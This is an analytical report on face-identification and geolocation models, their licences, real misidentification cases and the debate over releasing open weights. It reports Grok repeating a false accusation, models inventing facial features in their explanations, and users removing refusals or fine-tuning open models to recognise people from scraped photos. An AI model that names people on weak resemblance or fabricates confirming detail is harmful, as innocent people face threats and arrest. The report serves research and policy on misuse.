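Working out where a picture was taken can narrow down who is in it. PIGEON, a model from Stanford University, guesses the location from the picture alone. In *PIGEON* (2023), its developers listed useful applications, including navigation, geography teaching and investigative journalism, but warned that such systems could do harm as they became more precise. They withheld the weights and released only the code, "for academic validation." They were also wary of military use, and believed theirs was the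 first leading paper on the subject in five years without military funding.

*GeoLocSFT* (2025), which presented a later model, showed less concern about misuse. It answered "NA" to a publication checklist question about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, on the grounds that geolocation does not carry the same risk as generative models.

By 2026 a user no longer needed a special model to work out where a photograph was taken. *Not Where You Think* (2026) shows that general reasoning models can infer the locations of ordinary photographs, even without metadata or famous landmarks. Its proposed defence depends on the person who posts the picture, who would first run it through software that makes small changes to mislead the models. Keeping PIGEON's weights private may have protected people for a year or two, but it can protect few of them now.

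### ArcFace and AdaFace

ArcFace and AdaFace, the encoders that Cooper and Farid used, are free to download. InsightFace, the project that distributes ArcFace, publishes its code under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. But InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* restricts the trained weights to non-commercial academic research. According to InsightFace's *Face Recognition Model Licensing*, businesses can buy a licence for the same weights or for more accurate models that the project does not publish.

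The restriction serves a commercial purpose, and a company can pay to have it lifted. A volunteer who used ArcFace to name a suspect would break it, because that is not academic research. Nothing in the downloaded file checks who is using it or whose face they submit. InsightFace has a commercial reason to pursue a firm that uses its weights without paying, but it is unlikely to learn that a hobbyist has used them.

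AdaFace has looser terms. The AdaFace researcher minchul offers one version, *cvlface_adaface_ir101_webface4m*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The file is 261 megabytes, small enough for a phone. CVLFace offers another version and asks users to follow the licence of the training dataset. That dataset derives from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million pictures of some 100,000 people that Microsoft took from the web. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, so a user who wanted to comply would have to look up the terms of a dataset that its owner no longer offers.

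Third parties also distribute copies of encoders. UniFace hosts ArcFace weights and repeats the rule against commercial use. Mowshon hosts a copy of another encoder, LVFace, in *lvface weights*. The original LVFace page has an MIT license label but also a statement that the models are for non-commercial research only, and Mowshon does not resolve this contradiction.

### CLIP's celebrity test and its model card

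CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a general model of images and text, not specifically a face encoder. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures from the web to give a picture and a matching caption similar lists of numbers. Given a photograph and several possible captions, which can be people's names, CLIP ranks the captions by how well they fit the photograph.

OpenAI's researchers tested whether CLIP could name the celebrities in about 8,000 pictures and reported the results in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The best model's first choice was correct 59.2 percent of the time with 100 possible names and 43.3 percent with 1,000. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports 42.2 percent with 2,000 names. The researchers noted that specialised systems did better, but found the result noteworthy because CLIP had learned the names from its general training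 data. They warned that such abilities could make surveillance tools easier to build.

The list of names in the celebrity test always included the right one. When the right name is missing from a fixed list (an absent-target search), CLIP still ranks some name first.

CLIP can match a name to a face only if it learned the connection in training. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) uses this to detect whose pictures a developer trained on. The method gives a model photographs of a person and 1,000 possible names, each worked into 21 different phrases. If the model picks the right name, its training data probably included captioned pictures of that person.

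CLIP's licence and its model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses, conflict on face recognition. OpenAI's *Model Card* calls surveillance and facial recognition "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model," because there were too few testing norms and checks to ensure fair use. It also rules out any deployment, commercial or not. But CLIP has an MIT licence, which doesn't limit the field of use, according to Roboflow, a company that offers computer vision tools. The model card's limits are therefore requests that nothing enforces. Hugging Face counted 6.4 million downloads of one version of CLIP in a single month in 2026.

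OpenAI refused to release CLIP's training pictures. LAION, a German non-profit, then compiled an open substitute with links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the web, which others could search by picture. *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (2023) describes using a web page to search this index with celebrity faces. The index served as a ready-made gallery, and many captions contained names. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to child sexual abuse images in it, and published a cleaned version in 2024.

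### How well open vision-language models match faces

Licence terms for recent open-weight vision-language models vary. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the model. Meta's licence for Llama 4 prohibits inferring private information about people, including their identity, without a legal right to do so. It also doesn't license models that process images to people or companies based in the European Union. Meta can't see how people use downloaded copies, so it would have to learn of a breach from someone else.

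These models were poor at comparing faces until recently. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) showed 27 open models pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so guessing would score 50 percent. Thirteen of the models averaged below 55 percent. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81 percent, compared with 97 percent for an encoder built for face recognition. Qwen2-VL-7B did much worse on pictures of African people (60 percent) than on pictures of white people (77 percent), while the encoder scored at least 97 percent for every group. In the video tests of *HumanVideo-MME* (2025), two open Qwen models correctly answered 43 and 50 percent of the multiple-choice questions on face recognition, but over 94 percent of those on people's intentions.

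In a more recent test, an open general model appears to have outperformed specialist models. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, gave four open models 200,000 pairs of news photographs and asked them to score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. The best of the four, Google's Gemma 4, made errors in 1.3 percent of comparisons at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, compared with 5.6 percent for the best of three dedicated encoders.

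This comparison probably overstates how well Gemma 4 does against the encoders. The encoders missed about 6 percent of true matches at a false match rate of 0.1 percent and almost the same share at 0.01 percent. This suggests that some pairs failed for a reason other than the threshold, such as the software cropping the wrong face from the picture. In the 2025 benchmark, a similar encoder correctly classified about 99.8 percent of pairs from the same photo collection. Gemma 4 may also have recognised some of the people in that collection, since many are famous.

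Gemma 4 fell behind at the stricter threshold, where it missed 21 percent of true matches. Even that threshold is far too loose for a large search, since a false match rate of 0.01 percent means 100 wrong faces in a gallery of a million. Searching such a gallery with Gemma 4 would also require running the model a million times, once for each pair, whereas an encoder's stored lists can be compared very quickly.

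Gemma 4 would be more practical for reviewing a short list of candidates from an encoder. It also outputs reasons for its scores, such as a similar nose or face shape. Estrada-Real and colleagues describe earlier work in which such models compared faces better when given an encoder's score, but their explanations included facial features that nobody could verify or that were not there. A user who already suspects someone could easily mistake a fluent paragraph about matching cheekbones for independent confirmation.

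### Famous faces, unknown faces and wrong names

Open models are better at matching faces they can name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a face and asked which of four others was the same person, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The known faces were celebrities the model had named correctly at least once, and the unknown faces were AI-generated. All were East Asian men, so models could not match them by sex or ethnicity. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right face 84 percent of the time for known faces and 66 percent for unknown ones. Gemma 3 12B scored 50 percent for known faces and 37 percent for unknown ones.

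The models had more information about the unknown faces than their answers showed. The smallest Qwen3-VL model got 41 percent of them right when it had to answer in words, but when the researchers compared its internal lists of numbers for the faces, the closest match was right 71 percent of the time. Users of a hosted chatbot see only the words, but anyone with the weights can read the numbers and use the model as an encoder. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) tested several general models this way, with no training on face recognition, and reported a top score of 95.5 percent on one set of frontal celebrity portraits.

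Shahgir and colleagues also asked InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, to name 21 very famous people from four pictures each. It recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures, Cristiano Ronaldo in one, and none of the other 18 people.

| Answer from InternVL3.5-14B | Number of pictures |
|---|---|
| Right name | 9 |
| Said it did not know | 10 |
| Wrong name | 65 |

The model misidentified the footballer Lionel Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo twice and as the actor Chris Hemsworth once. The prompt told it to reply only with a sentence containing a name, which must have encouraged guessing, and the pictures were AI-generated variations on real photographs. Still, someone trying to identify a suspect might well use a similar prompt. Most of the wrong names belonged to other celebrities, whom few people would take for a suspect. Others, such as Tetsuro Yamada, sound like the names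 of ordinary people, and a user who looked one up could find somebody with that name, as happened to the two men called Steve Grove.

### Refusals in MultiPriv

Developers can train a model to refuse requests that threaten someone's privacy. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse. They invented 40 people and made ten linked pictures for each, including portraits, identity documents and medical records. The tasks included working out whether two pictures concerned the same person and following clues from a medical report through a vehicle licence to a home address.

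| Model | Weights | Refused | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Open | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL | Open | 1% | 88% |
| QvQ-72B | Open | 9% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 4% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 45% | 91% |

The two OpenAI models refused far more often than the others, but still less than half the time. When they answered, they were right about nine times in ten, so refusals rather than a lack of ability explain their low overall scores. GPT-5 refused about 30 percent of the tasks when set to think briefly and 68 percent when set to think at length. At its medium setting, it refused 43 percent in English and 56 percent in Chinese.

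Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, refused hardly more often than the open ones. Hosting lets a developer enforce refusals, but the developer must choose to do so. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. The people in MultiPriv were invented, so no model could have known them from its training. MultiPriv therefore measures whether a model will connect documents that a user already has, which is closer to compiling a file on someone than to naming a stranger.

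### Teaching a model new faces

A downloaded model can also learn new faces. In *DP2-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do with photographs collected from a person's social media. They trained existing open models further on pictures with descriptions that included names, possessions or relationships, such as partner or colleague. They had about 25 pictures of each person, some for training and the rest for testing. They also added AI-generated pictures of the same people to the training sets.

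The scenario that tested identity alone had ten people. After further training, the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B identified the person in 94 percent of tests when the user just asked for a description of the picture, and in 95 percent when the user asked specific questions. The same model as published had scored 50 percent in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's benchmark, no better than chance. Tests of a published model can therefore greatly understate what a user could get from it after a little further training.

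Telling ten people apart is much easier than finding one in a million, and Miao and colleagues reported no test on strangers. A model that has learned ten names may give one of them to a stranger. In one part of the study, heavily blurring the pictures tended to make models repeat what they had memorised, whatever the picture showed. An attacker who has named photographs of ten people already knows what they look like, so he learns little by training the model. The greater danger is that he could share it with others, who could then use it to recognise those ten people.

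Miao and colleagues also developed a defence that changes photographs in ways people can't see but that spoil the training. The model identified the person in 2 to 7 percent of tests when all the training pictures were protected, but in 51 to 66 percent when a fifth of them were not. Most people already have unprotected pictures online, so the defence would mainly help those who start sharing photographs now.

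### Hosted services and open weights compared

| Control | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The operator can block a kind of request and change the rule at any time | The user decides whether it stays |
| Logging | The operator can record who searched for whom | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The operator can cut off a user | There are no accounts |
| Withdrawal | The operator can switch the service off | The developer can take down its own page, but copies remain |
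| Correction | The operator can fix an error for every user at once | The developer can publish a new version, which users can ignore |

The refusal rates for open models in MultiPriv come from unaltered copies, whose refusals a user can remove.

The hosted column shows what operators could do, though they often do less. PimEyes, for example, enforces its self-search rule with only a tick box. Grok drew invented faces in the Kirk and Minneapolis cases, but once the first wrong name began to spread, xAI could have blocked such requests for all its users within hours. Nobody could have imposed such a block on an image model running on users' own computers.

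The record is clearest on withdrawal. Facebook could end its service and delete the face data because it held all of it, while Microsoft could only stop distributing MS-Celeb-1M. Six years later, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel still used an encoder trained on its pictures as their main comparison, and tested models on a dataset made from the same pictures. Mirror pages make withdrawal harder. Mowshon gives users a way to check that a copy of LVFace is identical to the original, and advises them to stay on one fixed version. That is good software practice, but users who follow it would keep the old model if its developer replaced it.

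Someone whom a hosted chatbot wrongly links to a crime can complain to one company, and a fix reaches everyone who uses the chatbot. If an open model makes the same mistake, it will keep making it on every computer that has a copy. Even hosted services get corrected only if the operator responds to complaints, and the Hamburg data protection authority got no reply from PimEyes.

### The encoder or the gallery

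In practice, galleries have been scarcer than encoders. Encoders are harder to build, but research groups have released good ones for free for years, and most of the people who named strangers in the cases from 2013 to 2026 did not need to build anything. The January 6 volunteers already had a face-comparison tool of their own, but some still used PimEyes because it could search pictures from across the web. PimEyes sells access to its gallery cheaply, but few people could assemble one like it.

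Companies have also treated the encoder and the pictures differently. OpenAI published CLIP but not the pictures it was trained on. InsightFace gives away its older encoders and charges for better ones. Facebook deleted a gallery that users had spent years labelling with their friends' names, but kept the encoder, which it could use again once it had new pictures.

The exceptions are famous people and small groups, such as a school or an office. A vision-language model may name famous people from memory, though InternVL did this poorly. Pictures of a small group are easy to collect, and someone who has them needs only an open encoder to identify its members.

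The best encoders may also still be scarce. A search of billions of pictures needs a false match rate well under one in a hundred million to avoid filling the results with strangers, but Estrada-Real and colleagues tested the dedicated encoders only down to one in ten thousand. An open encoder that works well on a class of 30 students could return hundreds of lookalikes from a gallery the size of PimEyes's.

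## What the cases have in common and where they differ

People who used face recognition software named the wrong person, and so did people who had only a blurred picture. The table lists nine misidentifications and one tip that led to the right man, in which John, a Reddit user, described a car after the Brown University shooting.

| Person accused | What suggested the name | Pool | Software | Who checked | Public before the check? |
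|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaheddin Barhoum and Yassine Zaimi, 2013 | Bags in crowd pictures | Photographed spectators | None | Police | Yes, on Reddit |
| Sunil Tripathi, 2013 | Resemblance | Anyone | Drawing and animation tools | FBI, by naming the bombers | Yes |
| Retired Chicago firefighter, 2021 | Letters on a hat | Retired firefighters | None | FBI, by arresting another man | Yes |
| Shauni Kerkhoff, 2025 | Similar walk | People in Capitol security video | Gait program | Unnamed analyst, then FBI | Yes |
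| Michael Mallinson, 2025 | Resemblance | Anyone with a picture online | Grok repeated the claim | Reporters | Yes |
| Michaela, 2025 | Picture in search results | Profiles the search returned | X's search | Reporters | Yes |
| Two men called Steve Grove, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Grok, perhaps a face search | Reporters | Yes |
| Mustapha Kharbouch, 2025 | Resemblance, probably also politics | Brown students | None | Police | Yes |
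| Robert Dillon, 2023–24 | Face search | Up to 38.5 million pictures | Face recognition | Police, a witness, a judge | No |
| Claudio Neves Valente, 2025 (correct) | John's description of a car | Cars in Providence | Number plate cameras | Detectives | No |

The consequences for the people wrongly accused ranged from abusive phone calls to jail.

| Person accused | What they suffered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
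| Barhoum and Zaimi | Their picture on a front page | Undisclosed settlement |
| Tripathi | Abuse of his family, an interrupted search | Apologies from Reddit |
| Retired Chicago firefighter | Calls from strangers | None known |
| Kerkhoff | Armed search, polygraph, leave from work | Retraction, pending lawsuit |
| Mallinson | Online accusations, closed his accounts | Press corrections |
| Michaela | Death threats | Press corrections |
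| The two Groves | Threats, one lost Facebook account | Press corrections |
| Kharbouch | Death threats, police questions | Officials dismissed the rumour |
| Dillon | Arrest, a night in custody, lost work | Dropped charges, pending lawsuit |

### The chance that a person who fits is the culprit

None of the accusers seems to have estimated how many innocent people would have matched equally well. Suppose 500,000 people were present at an attack, one of them was the culprit, and 1 innocent person in 1,000 resembles the person in the picture. About 500 innocent people would then match, so a person who matches has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being the culprit.

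A second clue can rule out most false matches. If 1 innocent person in 100 fits it, and fitting it is unrelated to looking like the picture, only about five innocent people fit both clues, down from about 500 who fit the first. With N innocent people, the chance that someone who fits both is the right person is 1 / (1 + N × r₁ × r₂), where r₁ is the share of innocent people who fit the first clue and r₂ is the share of those who also fit the second. A larger pool means more false matches, just as a larger gallery does.

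| Evidence | Innocent people who fit | Chance that a person who fits is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | 500 | 0.2% |
| Resemblance and an independent clue | 5 | 17% |
| Resemblance and two such clues | 0.05 | 95% |
| Resemblance and a detail from the same photograph | 450 | 0.2% |

In the last row, someone who has already noticed that two faces look alike adds that the jaws match. If nine in ten lookalikes have a similar jaw, the matching jaw rules out only 50 of the 500 people.

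The calculation assumes that the culprit was in the pool, that everyone in it was equally likely to be the culprit before the clues were considered, and that the culprit was certain to fit every clue. If there was only a 50 percent chance that the culprit was in the pool, the 17 percent falls to 9. If the culprit was not in the pool, as when Kharbouch's accusers looked among current students, it falls to zero. The shares are also invented, since nobody has measured how many people could be mistaken for the man in a particular blurred picture.

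To be evidence of guilt, a clue must also be more common among culprits than among innocent people. Tripathi's disappearance hardly raised the chance that he was a bomber, because few bombers have been missing for a month. It looked significant because few innocent people are missing.

John's clue was useful because the police could count how many cars fitted it, and only two did.

### How a wrong name comes to look confirmed

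Many people were sure of these names, though one chance in 500 should convince nobody. A weak suspicion can gain apparent support in five stages: people pick someone by resemblance, they look only for supporting facts, others who saw the same picture agree, people read silence or deletion as guilt, and the press or officials repeat the claim. The stages can overlap or come in a different order, and few of the cases went through all five.

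Tripathi, Kerkhoff, Mallinson and Dillon all came under suspicion because a person or a program found them similar to someone on camera. But Michaela did not look like the suspect in the Kirk shooting, and the Chicago firefighter's accusers started from a hat. Resemblance is the most common way to pick one person from a large pool on a single weak clue, but not the only way.

**A search for supporting facts.** An accuser who looks long enough will usually find something that seems incriminating. Suppose an accuser checks 100 unrelated details of an innocent person's life, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of seeming incriminating. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The high value that the table above gives an independent clue applies only if the accuser chose the clue before examining the candidate.

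Contrary evidence was available in Tripathi's case. Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, quote a Twitter user who doubted the match because Tripathi was 6 feet 2 inches tall and the suspect looked shorter. Another user noted that police radio had repeatedly described the missing suspect as white. Tripathi's family was of Indian heritage. In the paper's sample, 546 tweets questioned the rumour and 19,024 stated it as fact.

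The officer in Dillon's case had a duty to look for evidence in Dillon's favour, but he omitted what he had from the warrant application. Some Reddit users did look for facts in Barhoum's favour. Mallinson's accusers seem not to have looked for any, since the posts about him relied mainly on a supposed news report.

**Agreement about the same picture.** A large group can be more accurate than its members. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that Francis Galton collected 784 guesses at the weight of an ox at a farmers' fair, and the median was better than any single guess. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* sets out the usual explanation, which requires people's errors to be unrelated and their estimates to be right on average. When people see each other's estimates, they tend to move towards the most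 common ones. If those are wrong, the group agrees more closely without getting nearer to the truth.

Some groups do well even though their members influence each other. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* gives crowd votes on product designs and predictions of share prices as examples. It suggests this is because people choose whose opinions they see, which can preserve a variety of views across the group.

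Independent guessing would help less with a suspect's picture, because the same resemblance misleads everyone. If a thousand people independently think that Tripathi looks like Suspect 2, they have shown only that resemblance, which about 500 other innocent people in the example above would share. Many of these experiments also ask for numbers. One of the 32 questions in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* had an answer of 660°C. Guesses that are too high and too low can cancel out when averaged, which isn't possible with wrong names.

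The same applies to the people who endorsed the gait match for Kerkhoff and, in part, to the witness who picked Dillon after the software had. It also applies to Grok's reply about Mallinson, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, which added that the photo "appears to show him at the scene." The reply looked like a second opinion, but it was based on the same resemblance that the users asking Grok had seen.

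Maddock and colleagues record that when the Tripathi family took down their Facebook page, a Twitter user called the removal "weird." Kharbouch's accusers made a similar argument about Brown's website. An innocent family receiving hateful messages is very likely to take down its page, so the deletion is almost no evidence of guilt.

Speaking up does not reliably help. Dillon's denial did not prevent his arrest. Mallinson gave interviews, telling CHCH's *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk* that he was "an old socialist" who had not heard of Kirk before. Barhoum and Zaimi cleared themselves with the police but still appeared on a front page.

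**Repetition by the press or officials** was the stage that did most to spread Tripathi's name, through the false report about the police scanner. In Kerkhoff's case, Republican members of Congress promoted the article, according to The Bulwark, and Glenn Beck, the founder of the Blaze, called the story the biggest scandal in a century.

False identifications could spread without officials or the press taking part. PolitiFact found an X post with more than 992,000 views that falsely credited Fox News with naming Mallinson. An official denial also doesn't always stop a name from spreading once it has a large audience, as Kharbouch's case showed.

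### Whether corrections catch up

A false story can keep spreading even after an early correction. After the Boston bombing, Twitter users shared a photograph of an injured woman with the false story that her boyfriend had been about to propose and that she had died. The first tweet correcting the story came hours before tweets with the picture peaked. Maddock and colleagues compared how often users passed on false claims and corrections for four rumours.

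| Rumour | Share of false tweets that were retweets | Share of corrections that were retweets |
|---|---|---|
| A woman died before her boyfriend could propose | 65% | 51% |
| A girl of eight died running the marathon | 98% | 48% |
| Navy Seals or private contractors planted the bombs | 35% | 18% |
| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 80% | 71% |

Judging by the figures, users wrote many corrections themselves but passed on fewer of them. The gap was smallest for Tripathi, and his was the only one of the four rumours in which corrections eventually outnumbered false tweets. Users relied on reporters for the facts behind those corrections. Corrections nearly caught up with the false tweets at 5:21 a.m., when users were quoting an NBC statement that he was not a suspect, and overtook them at 6:48, as users shared the Associated Press report that named one of the real bombers.

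The Navy Seals rumour was harder to stop. It also started from pictures of two men in matching caps, trousers and boots with dark backpacks. Only 3.4 percent of the tweets corrected or doubted it, and Starbird and colleagues found that the people who wrote corrections seemed to be talking to each other and not to the believers. The rumour was still spreading when data collection ended, after the police had caught the surviving bomber. Naming the Tsarnaevs as the suspects contradicted the claim that Tripathi was Suspect 2, but someone who thinks the government staged an attack can treat an arrest as part of the plan. This may also explain why the theory of a cover-up at Brown outlasted the attorney general's denial.

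Other studies disagree about how well crowds correct themselves. Starbird and colleagues contrast their results with research on the 2010 earthquake in Chile, which found about one correcting tweet for each false one. Maddock and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which large rumours kept spreading after users had posted links to fact-checks. All these studies count posts, so they can't show how many people who saw a false accusation also saw the correction. Axios wrote in 2025 that corrections to such accusations are exceedingly rare and seldom spread as far as the accusations, but gave no count. TRT Balkan reported that Michaela's picture was still circulating, often on conspiracy-minded accounts, after she had publicly denied the claim.

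### Harm to the wrongly accused

There is little research on people accused online by strangers, but there is some on people wrongly accused of crimes in other ways. *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences* (Brooks and Greenberg, 2020) reviewed 20 papers. The most detailed figures come from 30 people in Britain, all legally innocent, most of them teachers and care workers accused of abuse.

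| Effect reported | People out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Damaged reputation or stigma | 29 |
| Withdrawal from other people | 26 |
| Depression | 23 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 18 |
| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder | 17 |

Eight of the 23 with depression also had suicidal thoughts. *Evil is Real and Attitude is Everything*, a later study of people wrongly convicted, found a lower rate. When asked what problems had followed, 31 participants (55 percent) described effects on their mental health. An open question like this probably misses symptoms that a direct question would find.

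These rates may not apply to someone like Mallinson. The studies are small and have no comparison group, and many participants had spent years in prison. Others had faced accusations of abuse, which are hard to disprove, whereas most of the people accused online were cleared within days, when someone else was arrested or named. But online accusations reach many more strangers, and the studies do not measure the effect of suddenly receiving many death threats. Several of the papers also found depression, anxiety or stigma among relatives of the accused, and in Tripathi's case the family suffered all of the abuse.

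Brooks and Greenberg report that people found it particularly hard to recover their sense of who they were if they had received no formal apology or public statement of innocence. Few people in these cases got either. A moderator of r/findbostonbombers apologised and asked users to remove links about Tripathi. But Tripathi's sister told Mother Jones (*My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*) that, apart from a few individuals and some broadcasters, the news organisations whose staff had spread his name had not apologised to the family. The documents that the authorities released after finding the gunman do not mention Kharbouch, and Cercone reports that neither the attorney general's office nor the Providence police answered PolitiFact's questions about him. Blaze News retracted its article about Kerkhoff but defended the reporting.

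Compensation is even harder to get. Barhoum, Zaimi, Kerkhoff and Dillon could sue because a newspaper, a media company or a police force had acted against them. Mallinson, Michaela and the two Groves were harmed mostly by anonymous users, each responsible for a small part of the damage.

False accusations can also take up investigators' time. After the Brown case, Darnell Weaver, the head of the Rhode Island State Police, said that the rumours, leaks and misinformation "were not helpful in this investigation."

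### What separated good outcomes from bad ones

The best explanation for the good outcomes is that, before acting on a name, somebody checked it against evidence that could have ruled it out. The detectives in Providence did this before seeking a warrant. The police in Dillon's case had such evidence but arrested him anyway. Good records help only if the person who holds them is willing to drop the suspect.

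Keeping a name private also matters, but it protects people more from the public than from the police. If Kharbouch's accusers had sent his name only to the tip line, he would probably have faced a few questions from detectives and no death threats. But Dillon was arrested and Kerkhoff, by her account, went through an armed search even though neither had been publicly named.

Whether people used software explains less of the difference between the cases. Crowds misidentified Tripathi, Kharbouch and the Chicago firefighter without a face search, while PimEyes helped investigators find two actual fugitives, Richard Burrows and Daniela Klette. But software changes who can come under suspicion, because a face search can return people with no connection to the place.

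Luck also played a part. Neves Valente switched the number plates on his rental cars, according to Fortune (2025). If he had changed the Florida plates before John saw the car, John's description would have been much less distinctive.

These comparisons rest on a few famous cases, which are a poor guide to how often each method fails. Reporters cover wrong names that spread widely or lead to an arrest, and correct tips that solve major crimes. Suppose volunteers name 1,000 people by one method and get 100 wrong, and name 100 people by another and get 50 wrong. If reporters hear about one wrong name in ten, the first method will have ten known victims and the second only five, although the second is wrong five times as often.

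The cases that ended well also tended to involve detectives with cameras, records and DNA, so it is hard to tell how much a good clue helped and how much a well-equipped police force did. A sample of ordinary tips would be more informative, such as those the FBI received about the January 6 pipe bomber or those in Providence's tip-line records from December 2025. Researchers could sort the tips by how the sender arrived at a name, then count how many in each group were wrong and how many led the police to question or search an innocent person.

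## The arguments for and against releasing the weights

A developer with a finished vision model has to decide about its weights before anyone knows how people will use them. The case against publishing a model that can identify people has five premises:

1. More untrained people will run face searches.
2. In many of these searches, the person sought will not be in the gallery.
3. Users often accept a wrong candidate.
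4. Some of those users will publish the name.
5. The developer can neither stop them nor correct their copies of the model.

If all five premises hold, publishing the weights leads to false accusations that nobody would otherwise have made. The developer might still publish, because the accusations could be few and the benefits large. Each premise also faces a serious objection.

### Marginal risk

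Much of the disagreement is about how many searches a release would add. Researchers discuss this in terms of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it: naming the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, judging how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and stating the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that the paper reviews left out part of this assessment.

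They worked through two examples. Open models added little risk in the search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. Open models added considerable risk with sexual deepfakes. People had long made fake sexual pictures with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them of a specific person, on a phone or laptop, and users could easily bypass the safeguards.

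The kinds of misuse they surveyed did not include identifying strangers. This resembles making deepfakes in that the users are often individuals at home and the models are small. But a deepfake requires only the model and some pictures of the victim, while naming a stranger also requires a gallery.

NTIA (2024), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, took up the same idea in a report on open weights that July. In the chapter *Background*, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from similar models with private weights, from other technologies, and from weights that are already public. The report deals with large models and treats any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters as another technology. The 261-megabyte AdaFace encoder has about 65 million, so encoders of this size are among the technologies with which NTIA would compare a new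 model.

By this test, a new encoder about as good as ArcFace adds almost no risk. But NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. If each developer compares a new model only with the last one published, each release can look harmless even when the releases together add a lot of risk. Comparing the new model with tools from several years earlier would show the total increase, but it would also count the risk added by other developers' releases against the latest developer.

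The evidence has settled little since 2024. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and a comparison at release does not establish how much harm follows later.

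### Public encoders and scarce galleries

Anyone who wants to search a folder of portraits can already download ArcFace, so releasing another encoder of similar accuracy would probably lead to few extra searches. This argument is weaker if the new model is much more accurate or much easier to use.

Suppose a public encoder makes one false match in a million comparisons and the new one makes one in 160 million. A search of 10 million collected pictures would return about ten strangers with the public encoder, but would have only a 6 percent chance of returning any with the new one. The new encoder's accuracy would make a home-built search engine worth using. Ease of use could matter as much as accuracy. A vision-language model that answers questions in a chat window would reach people who would never install an encoder, just as open image models reached people who could not use Photoshop.

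Such users would still lack a gallery like PimEyes's. Most of the searches added by a release would therefore run on small collections, such as photos of a company's staff or pictures copied from a local Facebook group, though larger collections sometimes leak. Some users would connect the model to web search.

The shortage of galleries reduces the number of added searches but raises the share that cannot find the right person, because small galleries seldom include that person.

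### Accuracy when the right person is absent

A developer could argue that releasing a better model reduces misidentification because it makes fewer errors. This is partly right, since an accurate encoder with a strict threshold usually returns nothing when the person is not in the database, which protects innocent people better than a crowd comparing photographs does. But the person who downloads the encoder chooses the threshold, and can set it so low that every search for someone who is not in the database returns a wrong face.

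The threshold that comes with free software can be loose. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, tested ArcFace through DeepFace, a free software package, at the threshold its developers recommend. They generated 50,000 artificial faces and drew galleries of 167 from them. They searched each gallery for 167 faces, 84 of which were not in it, and repeated the procedure 256 times. They also darkened, blurred, turned and shrank the images they searched with by varying amounts.

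At that threshold, wrong matches were substantially more common than misses, even in such a small gallery. Wrong matches were most frequent when the pictures were clear. As picture quality worsened, they generally became less frequent, while misses increased, especially at low resolution. Wrong matches were also often more frequent for Black people, particularly Black women.

Earlier studies found that blur and low resolution can increase wrong matches, so the fall probably depends on the threshold, the gallery and the encoder. The artificial faces may also have raised the number of wrong matches, because Cuellar and colleagues generated them with a setting that pulls each face somewhat towards an average one, making them more alike than real faces.

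The user then has to reject the wrong candidates, which 57 percent of the participants tested by Stewart and Kukucka failed to do in one task and 74 percent in the other. Stewart and Kukucka think real searches could be worse, because their candidates were not very similar to the suspects, and only one had an average similarity rating above the middle of the scale. Naser and colleagues found lower rates, 28 to 41 percent depending on the layout, which may fit a home user better because they used AdaFace to choose the faces. Participants who compared faces with the target more often also made slightly more wrong picks, so careful checking may not be enough.

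People also often fail to correct a good system's errors, as Hua and colleagues found. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found this even on pairs of faces that people usually find easy.

Greater accuracy also does harm when the right person is present. An accurate model names strangers correctly more often, which helps a stalker or an employer looking for protesters. The complaints about PimEyes were largely about correct results.

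### Boston, PimEyes and Grok

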